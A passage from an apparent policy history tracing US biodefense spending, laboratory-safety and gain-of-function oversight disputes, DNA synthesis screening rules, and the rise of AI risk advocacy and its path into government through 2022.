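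Meanwhile the government had been stockpiling the old vaccine. By 2007 more than $12 million worth had expired, and GAO warned that losses could exceed $100 million a year unless the health department shared the stockpile with the Pentagon, which used the vaccine constantly. The department had also planned to keep three expired lots for use in an emergency, against FDA rules.

By the end of the ten years the department had committed about $3.3 billion of the original $5.6 billion. Congress had moved or cancelled the rest, and most of what it moved, about $1.8 billion, went to BARDA. The money paid for stocks of anthrax, smallpox and botulism treatments, but large drug companies mostly stayed away. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service found that the government still had no countermeasure for many of the threats on its list.

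BioShield shows the risk of treating new money as a sign of priority. Congress could appropriate $5.6 billion in a single vote, but the department did not yet know how to buy a vaccine that was still in development.

### The microbiologists' letter

The most organised opposition came from scientists. On 4 March 2005 *Science* published an open letter to Elias Zerhouni, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, led the effort. The 758 signers had received NIH grants for research on bacteria and fungi or had helped to judge applications for them. By their count, grants to study harmless bacteria that scientists use as models had fallen by 41 percent since 2001, while grants that mentioned germs such as anthrax and plague had risen by 1,500 percent (UCSF 2005). The signers wanted more of the money to go to diseases that were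 already making people ill.

NIAID, the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases, replied within two weeks. In *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), its officials argued that the money was additional. They said the administration had meant to give about $1.5 billion a year to some agency, and that if NIH had not received it, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security would have. NIAID's non-biodefense budget had grown by half, from $1.74 billion in 2000 to $2.65 billion in 2005.

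The officials also disputed the signers' figures. They said the signers had looked only at grants that passed through four review panels, although between 21 and 30 panels handled work on bacterial physiology. They also objected that the signers had searched for germs' names in grant summaries, which is unreliable because many scientists mention plague without studying it, and had compared a five-year period with one that was eight months shorter. The shorter period explains only part of the fall in grants. At a steady rate, it would have contained about 13 percent fewer grants, but the signers found 41 percent fewer.

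NIAID's own counts partly support each side. It funded 3,242 research projects outside biodefense in 2001 and expected to fund 3,280 in 2005. But the number had fallen by 6 percent since its peak in 2003, while biodefense projects had gone from 491 to 887. Officials blamed inflation and a flat budget. The signers were probably right that their area of microbiology had shrunk and wrong to suggest that infectious disease research as a whole had. The budget tables cannot show whether scientists moved from basic work to biodefense because the new money was there.

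Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that 77 scientists working inside NIH also complained, and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers. NIAID's biodefense request for 2006 was $1.66 billion, almost the same as the year before. Critics had published their objection in a leading journal, but the programme had bipartisan support in Congress, and many laboratories now depended on it.

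### Who was the threat?

The dispute over research money rested on an older disagreement about whether terrorists could carry out a serious biological attack. Milton Leitenberg, the critic of Dark Winter's transmission rate, argued in a 2005 study for the Army War College that officials had exaggerated the danger for years on very thin evidence. He wrote that terrorist groups had shown interest in biological weapons but hardly any skill. Papers and equipment found in Afghanistan showed that al-Qaeda had wanted anthrax but, in his view, had achieved little.

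His best example was Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, the administration had said that Iraq had biological weapons, some of them made in mobile laboratories, and this fear had helped justify the smallpox drive. Inspectors found no active programme. Much of the story about mobile laboratories had come from one Iraqi defector, who had made it up. But a presidential commission that examined these failures reported in 2005 that analysts had also underestimated how far al-Qaeda's biological work in Afghanistan had progressed.

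In February 2010 the Justice Department closed its investigation of the anthrax letters and named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense institute in Maryland, as the only attacker. Its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) traces the spores to a batch he had made and kept. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008, when prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no jury weighed the evidence. In 2011 a scientific committee concluded that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle where the spores had come from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The committee did not say that the FBI had the wrong man, and its head called the science "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011).

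Investigators thought Ivins was partly motivated by fear for the Army's anthrax vaccine programme, to which he had given much of his career and which had been in trouble before the letters revived it. If they were right, a biodefense researcher carried out the attack that did most to advance the field.

Critics argued that the only fatal biological attack in modern American history had required a government scientist and the government's own strain and equipment, and that the government had responded by giving many more people the same access. Advocates could answer that one person working alone had made a deadly powder and that the next might make more of it. Both points are fair, but the advocates' point supports guarding laboratories at least as strongly as it supports buying vaccine.

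### A forecast with a date

In December 2008 a commission created by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent warned that, unless the world acted decisively and with great urgency, it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It added that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear.

The forecast was looser than the prediction of mass death that people took it for. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports an objection from Henry Sokolski, one of the nine commissioners. He said the government estimate behind the forecast would have counted both an extremely unlikely nuclear attack and a single letter that killed one or several people. Graham had argued a few weeks earlier that the anthrax letters killed only five people but cost the country billions. Representative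 Jane Harman, who chaired a House subcommittee on intelligence and terrorism, said it was time to "retire the fear card".

No terrorist carried out a mass-casualty biological or nuclear attack before the end of 2013. In April of that year someone mailed letters containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, to President Obama and a senator, but nobody fell ill. On the loosest reading, those letters might fulfill the report's prediction, though its readers surely had a different kind of attack in mind.

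The failure of one forecast does not prove that the danger was small. An event with a 55 percent chance fails to happen 45 percent of the time, and a commissioner could say that governments had heeded the warning. The commission made the second defence difficult in January 2010, when it issued a report card that gave the government a failing grade on its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, while WMD Commission (2010) repeated the forecast unchanged. A forecast that stays the same whether or not governments act gives officials very little information. Sokolski's objection is more damaging than the missed date, because one probability had covered events whose death tolls differed by a factor of perhaps a hundred thousand.

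### Did the money help against a natural epidemic?

Advocates answered critics by arguing that the money would be useful even if no attack came. Nunn had told Congress this in July 2001, and Anthony Fauci, who directed NIAID, made the same case for research. Of the $78.8 billion budgeted for civilian biodefense between 2001 and 2014, Sell and Watson classed $64.9 billion, or 82 percent, as funding for programmes that also had other goals. Their test was generous, since a programme qualified if it served even one purpose beyond biodefense, and they worked for a center that had campaigned for the money. But health officials did use biodefense grants for ordinary outbreaks, and NIAID spent some of its share on food poisoning and drug-resistant tuberculosis.

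In the harder test of COVID-19, several tools that Congress had created for bioterrorism worked very well. BARDA paid to develop vaccines and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether they would work. This combined BioShield's purchase guarantee with payments during development. The FDA used an emergency power dating from the 2004 act to authorize the first vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, a comparison of the United States and South Korea, traces that power to the response to the anthrax letters.

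The same power held back coronavirus testing in February 2020. Once the health secretary had declared an emergency, hospital laboratories needed the FDA's authorisation to use tests of their own. The kit that CDC sent out was faulty, and the FDA did not relax the rule until 29 February, so for most of a month the country could test very few people.

The stockpile did worse. It had handed out most of its protective masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that nearly half of the stockpile's yearly budget had gone to anthrax vaccine for most of the previous decade. Funding for health departments had also fallen. Sell and Watson show that the state and local preparedness grants proposed for 2014 were 30 percent below their 2002 level, and the hospital programme was 46 percent below its 2006 level. Laboratories had received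 only what *Giants on Clay Feet* calls a "brief surge" of money.

Spending on vaccines and drugs had therefore fared better than spending on nurses, laboratory staff and spare hospital beds. Companies lobbied for vaccines and drugs, including through an alliance that O'Toole's center had formed with drug manufacturers, and the offices that bought them survived. Staff and beds cost money every year and had weaker defenders. Henderson's original case in the 1990s had been about those nurses and laboratory staff, and he had been right about them.

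In October 2019 the biodefense center, by then back at Johns Hopkins, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn had co-founded, published an index of 195 countries' readiness for an epidemic. The United States ranked first, but it later lost more than 1.1 million people to COVID-19 and had one of the highest death rates among wealthy countries. The index counted laboratories, plans and laws but did not measure whether political leaders would use them or whether the public would believe health officials.

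## The dispute over dangerous pathogen research, 2011–2026

Campaigners for biodefense had warned about terrorists and hostile states, but from 2011 some scientists, including veterans of that campaign, warned about experiments that the government was funding to prepare for epidemics.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, announced that his laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had done similar work. NIH had helped fund both projects, and the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

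The dispute is over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger ability. Most such research is harmless, but a small part of it could make a germ more contagious or more deadly. Defenders of this part say it helps scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics say that safer methods can answer most of the same questions, and that an escape from a laboratory could start the pandemic the research was supposed to prevent. The nearest precedent was the "Russian flu" of 1977, a strain so similar to one from the 1950s that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

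In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Anthony Fauci of NIAID and Francis Collins, NIH's director, defended the experiments in the *Washington Post*. Thirty-nine flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

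At the end of March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Its members had read revised versions of both papers, heard officials assess the security risk in private, and learned that the government had no practical way to give the details only to approved scientists. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to get this result.

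During the same meeting the government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research that someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. It required agencies to assess the risks of projects they themselves funded if the work involved any of seven kinds of experiment on any of 15 listed germs and toxins.

### Three accidents and a petition

Concern about laboratory safety returned in the summer of 2014. On 19 June CDC announced that dozens of its staff might have come into contact with live anthrax that colleagues thought they had killed. On 8 July officials disclosed that a scientist had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on NIH's campus. Three days later CDC admitted that one of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of mild flu virus with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory.

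On 14 July eighteen experts who had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits and compared the work with safer methods. The Cambridge Working Group included Osterholm, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, Thomas Inglesby, who had helped to write Dark Winter, and Richard Ebright, who had led the microbiologists' protest of 2005. More than 300 people eventually signed the group's statement. Two weeks after its release, a rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was essential for understanding disease and that researchers could do it safely.

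On 17 October 2014 the White House science office and the health department stopped new funding for experiments that they expected to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. They asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily while the government assessed the risks and benefits. NIH told 18 teams to stop, then let several resume by the end of the year.

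Officials presented the pause as part of their response to the accidents, and the timing is consistent with that. Critics had questioned the flu experiments since 2011 but had not stopped the funding. In December 2013, 56 scientists asked the European Commission for a similar assessment. Europe had no such series of accidents in the news, and its governments did not pause funding.

None of the accidents involved gain-of-function research. They were failures of handling and storage, and the government ordered the obvious remedies of inventories, training and closer supervision. The accidents alone do not explain why officials also singled out experiments on three kinds of virus, mostly at universities. Three months earlier, the working group had proposed almost the same policy, a halt tied to an assessment. Ebright also testified at the House hearing on the anthrax accident, two days after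 the group's statement appeared.

The accidents probably made officials want to act, and the group's argument probably shaped which research they stopped. Even this may overstate the petition's influence, because the health department had been reviewing H5N1 proposals individually since 2013 and its staff knew the arguments well.

### Review behind closed doors

The government paid a consulting firm about $1 million for the assessment, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. In 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The White House science office published guidance in January 2017, and in December the health department set up a committee of officials to review proposals for research that might create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. NIH lifted the pause the same day.

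The department did not name the committee's members or publish its reasoning. In early 2019 *Science* revealed that the committee had approved new work by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories. Lipsitch and Inglesby protested that officials had made the decision in secret. The committee reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years, partly because the funding agencies chose which ones to send to it.

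The party positions of the time look odd now. A Democratic administration had imposed the pause, and Donald Trump's first administration lifted it.

### COVID-19 and a party label

COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, where a laboratory studied bat coronaviruses. NIH had paid for some of its work through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. Some scientists and officials suspected a laboratory accident, while others thought the evidence pointed to infected animals at a market, and the question is still open. NIH ended EcoHealth's grant in April 2020. At hearings in 2021 Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, accused Fauci of having funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it. They were partly arguing about a definition. NIH held that the work fell outside the 2017 rules, while critics thought those rules were far too narrow.

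Florida, under a Republican governor, banned such research in 2023. Biden's officials moved more slowly. In 2022 they asked the advisory board to review the rules. That December Congress, with votes from both parties, barred the health department from funding foreign organisations to study dangerous pathogens in "countries of concern". In May 2024 the White House science office issued a new policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the new policy combined dual-use research and research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, which separate policies had covered. Universities spent a year preparing for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025.

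On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), telling officials to revise or replace the existing oversight policy within 120 days. In it he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research "with insufficient levels of oversight". Officials added in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) that a laboratory accident had probably caused COVID-19. The trade press disputed this, including Fierce Biotech in *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*.

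Some specialists tried to make the subject less partisan again. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, Nunn's Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) placed the order in a "longstanding bipartisan tradition" but warned that it threatened research the country needed against epidemics.

### What replaced the 2024 policy

The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The ban covers research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily. If experts see only a "non-trivial likelihood" of such an outcome, the project counts as potential gain-of-function research, and a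 single independent body must review it and advise the funding agency. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal life science funding for up to five years.

Whether the government bans a project or merely reviews it therefore depends on the difference between "substantial" and "non-trivial". The researcher makes the first judgement in writing, and the university certifies it under penalty of law. The policy has no list of germs and covers any microorganism that can harm any living thing, so it relies mainly on the words about serious harm to society to exclude ordinary microbiology.

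ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, calls this a "single, clear standard" in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Many scientists disagreed. Lipsitch thought the policy might prove both too loose and too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The microbiologists' society told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that the country should invest in safe laboratories instead of prohibiting useful work (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

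The clearest evidence for their worry is the list of projects that officials had already suspended. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Others studied antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen.

The policy's timetable is also confusing, because one passage gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance and another gives them 120. The 120 days ended on 17 November. In the second half of that month, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still told researchers that flagged NIH projects would stay paused until NIH published its own requirements.

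| Measure | What it covered | Who judged the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of March 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents | Funding agencies |
| Pause of October 2014 | Some flu, SARS and MERS experiments | White House, health department and NIH |
| Framework of December 2017 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Unnamed health department committee |
| Policy of May 2024 | Two categories of research, longer list of agents | Universities, funding agencies and federal reviewers |
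| Policy of July 2026 | Any agent, seven outcomes | Researchers and universities, then one independent body |

Between 2011 and 2019, critics with good access to officials won a three-year pause, a large study and a review committee. They did not win independent or open review, or penalties like those that now exist. The penalties came after Republicans took up the cause. Paul had proposed an independent review board in a 2024 bill, and the 2026 policy created something similar by executive action.

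In exchange, the critics lost control of the details. Lipsitch had spent years asking for stricter rules for a small number of experiments, and he got a policy whose scope he could not predict. The 2024 policy, which specialists had helped shape, lasted a year before a new president ordered its replacement. The effect of partisanship is hard to separate from that of COVID-19, because the issue became partisan during the pandemic. A disaster of that size might have produced stricter rules even if the parties had agreed about its origin.

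### Screening orders for DNA

Trump's order of May 2025 also dealt with synthetic DNA, on which the parties hardly differed. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and a customer could try to buy part of a dangerous germ. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. In the mid-2000s private groups wrote software that DNA companies could use to check orders. The health department issued voluntary guidance on screening orders in 2010.

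In April 2024, following an instruction in Biden's order on AI, the White House science office required recipients of federal life science grants to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that said they screened orders. Trump's order told officials to revise or replace these rules within 90 days, and they did so 15 months late.

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, issued on 5 November 2026, keeps the basic design but makes it stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the requirements. Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a screening service that NIST has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block any job that a verified service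 has not authorised. Suppliers previously vouched for themselves. The health department will now keep a public list of those that qualify, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

NIH grant holders must start buying DNA from listed suppliers by 13 July 2027 and machines by 11 October 2027, and the 2024 requirements apply until then. The rules do not cover privately funded laboratories and companies. NTI also points out that a future president can rewrite the policy and that NIST's duties depend on available funding.

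Closing the private gap requires a statute, and the DNA synthesis industry has asked for one. Companies that spend money on screening lose business to rivals that don't, so a rule covering every company would help them. In June 2026 their leaders signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, along with Nobel laureates, security experts from both parties and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that published the paper, helped organise the letter.

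In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes the momentum to this industry support, security concerns shared by both parties, and biosecurity incidents. She works at the center that D. A. Henderson founded, which has long favoured screening, but she warns of regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Her concern is reasonable when established suppliers ask for standards that smaller competitors might struggle to meet.

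Advocates have now set measurable targets for DNA screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, calls for more than 80 percent of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also calls for 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, without making DNA expensive or slow to obtain for honest buyers.

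Congress has several bills to choose from, including one from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, as the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes. NTI wants the sponsors of the main Senate and House bills to merge them. The House bill went to committee on 31 August 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

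## AI risk from a conference to government offices, 2015–2022

### Puerto Rico

In January 2015, people who warned about advanced AI had no real incident to point to, while those who warned about cyberattacks or disease could always cite a break-in or outbreak, however small. Those worried about AI feared that researchers would build systems more capable than humans and fail to control those systems' goals. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). The best systems of the time could label photographs and play simple video games, and many AI researchers thought the subject belonged in fiction.

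The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer group founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, tried to change researchers' minds directly. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for about 80 people. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific committee included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Google's director of research, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The organisers kept journalists out and forbade participants to repeat one another's remarks without permission. Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in a three-hour session on whether machine intelligence might suddenly "explode". Sessions on jobs and on the law were just as long.

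By the end of the conference, nearly everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, according to the institute's review of the year, *2015* (Conn, 2015). Thousands of others signed later, including Stephen Hawking. The letter asked for so little that an engineer who wanted self-driving cars to stop crashing could sign it without believing that AI might wipe out humanity, so the number of signatures is poor evidence that researchers feared extinction. Musk still took the letter as an endorsement of AI safety. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), and he gave the institute $10 million for research.

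Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants, and 37 of them shared about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied $1.186 million of this. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped it review the applications. Open Philanthropy worried that any work in the field might lead to "counterproductive regulation", though it expected grants like this one to reduce that risk overall. The AI campaign began by funding scientists to work on the problem and asked governments for very little, whereas campaigners on computer attacks and bioterrorism had wanted directives and budgets.

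### The White House's first answer

In 2016 the White House science office held public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and asked for written comments, of which it received 161. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian group that had studied the control of advanced AI for years, reprinted some of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed research topics, such as how to stop a system from resisting shutdown. The main professional society for AI researchers wrote that most of its field was sceptical about "superintelligent AI". Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

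Experts disagreed, and officials mostly sided with the sceptics. In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". According to the report, the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should work on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, pay for some longer-term research, and watch for signs of rapid progress. Senator Nunn had made a similar case for biodefense money in 2001, but officials now used the reasoning to argue that the more extreme danger needed no policy of its own.

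Their argument depended on having plenty of time. In the report's covering letter, two senior officials called it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years, that is, by 2036. Yet the report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Both could be true only if the chances rose very steeply between 2036 and 2040. The report fairly describes the survey's predictions as highly uncertain, but the forecast in the letter was uncertain too.

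MIRI called the result "very promising" because officials had acknowledged the subject and recommended research on it. President Obama told *Wired* that there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that might show that general intelligence was approaching. But he said he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. The advocates had gained a few sympathetic paragraphs but none of the four signs of executive priority.

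That same month Baum (2016), who ran a small institute on catastrophic risks, described a more practical obstacle. Private companies paid AI experts so well that few went into government, which left officials with little ability to make good policy on any kind of AI. Over the next six years, donors concentrated on supplying the government with such experts.

### A think tank with five years' money

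In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Like the Sloan Foundation's grants to the Hopkins biodefense center, the money let staff choose their subjects without having to please a client agency.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why the foundation funded the center. The foundation expected officials to face more and more decisions about AI and thought the outcome would depend on how well informed they were. It chose the center largely because of its director, Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research organisation. Security officials respected him, and the foundation thought him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. It also believed that he broadly shared its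 interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to apply this idea to both donations and careers, became a main source of early funding for work on AI risk.

The foundation's second worry about Washington was that security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents or arms races. It agreed on this with Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, and wrote that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make those risks much worse. It also feared that a prominent new center might lead governments to regulate AI too early.

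One of the center's stated goals was to prepare its staff, students and affiliates for "key roles within the policy community". Its founding team had expertise on both China and AI risk. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of open sources on Chinese science and technology. Helen Toner had advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing. Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had written a book on computer attacks between states.

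The foundation added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38.92 million that August, bringing the total to $101.9 million. CSET says that by then it had more than 50 staff and had published more than 120 reports, and that former employees were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

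### The commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in its 2018 defense act. The mandate quoted in the commission's *Final Report* begins with national competitiveness and ways to keep a technological advantage, though it also includes ethics and the risks of military use. Congress had therefore framed AI mainly as a matter of competitiveness before the commissioners met.

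Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. The other thirteen members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Matheny was a member, as was Horvitz, who had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. General Marsh's commission on infrastructure in the 1990s had delivered one report after fifteen months, but Schmidt's issued recommendations throughout its term, some with draft text for a law or executive order. Congress put 19 of them into the defense act for 2021 before the commission had finished its final report, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). The commission's work illustrates Cairney's advice to have the solution ready before officials start paying attention.

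When the final report came out in March 2021, Schmidt, Work and colleagues told the House that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade (*Joint Written Testimony*, 2021). They wanted Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead" of China in advanced chips and to work with allies to restrict exports of the machines that make them.

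The testimony treated safety mainly as a condition of using more AI. The commissioners warned that if systems behaved unpredictably, leaders wouldn't adopt them and Congress wouldn't pay for them. They recommended that the United States reaffirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it discuss with rivals how AI might destabilise a crisis. But they rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in the country's interest. Horvitz had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. He may have changed his mind, or seen the commission's broader wording as a different question. Either way, someone who had supported the advocates' cause had joined a consensus built on competition with China. Critics of the commission warned that this approach could start an arms race, a worry Danzig shared.

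### Borrowing the experts

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow a specialist from a university, a state government or an eligible non-profit, usually for up to two years. The specialist remains an employee of the lender, and the two organisations agree on who will pay.

Donors can help fill government posts this way without paying anyone in government. A foundation gives a center several years of funding, and the center hires technical people it could not otherwise afford to keep. They work beside former officials, learn how agencies make decisions and build a reputation. When an administration needs someone who understands AI, the center's alumni can recommend a colleague whose work they know, and the agency borrows that person. The expert later returns to a think tank or joins a company, now with better contacts, and can recommend the next person.

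Matheny and Buchanan both followed this route. Matheny held senior White House posts on technology and national security from March 2021 to June 2022, where he brought in Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner obtained personnel records under the freedom of information law and reported on them in April 2026 in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. According to the records, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

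The newspaper put Open Philanthropy's support for the center at $97 million between 2019 and 2021, slightly less than the total of the published grants. It also noted that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time the two men entered government. Anthropic later supported chip export controls, which Buchanan had helped design. By 2025 Moskovitz's stake was reportedly worth about $500 million, and he transferred it to his charity that year to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

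Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had reported only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Its use was not limited to people worried about AI risk. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* describes what appears to be a similar arrangement for placing staff supported by Schmidt's charity.

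The records document how Buchanan entered government and who paid him, but they contain no instruction from a donor. The *Examiner* itself conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. That is probably the better explanation here, but the donor still had influence. Georgetown could offer the White House an expert on AI and security because a foundation had decided to fund such experts and had picked a director with views close to its own. Officials would have had more trouble finding a critic of export controls who had no similar center behind him.

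In 2022, Matheny became head of RAND, the think tank where Willis Ware had warned about computer break-ins in 1967.

### The fellowships

Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, wanted to widen this route. While recruiting there, he had noticed that people with technical knowledge usually had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, and that there were few training programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy let him run a fellowship in-house, with almost $3 million for the 2022 class. He then turned it into a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

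In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot describes a programme in three phases. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, talk to possible hosts until both sides agree on a match, and then work full time for one or two years. Most received a base salary of $105,000. He did not want to match AI companies' pay because he wanted people who would later stay on at government salaries.

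Of the first 15 fellows, ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity, according to Open Philanthropy's list. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Their hosts included two organisations from the biodefense campaign, the Johns Hopkins center and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Some fellows worked on issues other than extreme risks, including one who helped the health department run its programme of free COVID-19 tests and masks and another who worked on fairness in government technology.

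Fellowships raise a sharper question about donors than Buchanan's loan did, because philanthropic money paid the fellows while they worked in government. Zwetsloot said that fellows and hosts chose the work, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that it refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. By 2025, after two years of criticism of this network by journalists and senators, nine fellows had worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Placements in both parties' offices make a partisan motive unlikely, but they don't show whether the fellows changed any decision.

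### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them, and certain machines for making advanced chips. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also limited the help Americans could give to advanced chip factories in China and covered some foreign products that depended on American technology.

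Officials had already told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it would need licences to sell its two best chips to China. Nvidia told investors that this put about $400 million of one quarter's sales at risk. Cybersecurity campaigners had failed for twenty years to win a general legal duty on business, but officials imposed a duty on chip companies within months. The officials needed no new statute, because a 2018 law already let the Commerce Department control exports. The companies also had to justify supplying a military rival.

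### Who designed them

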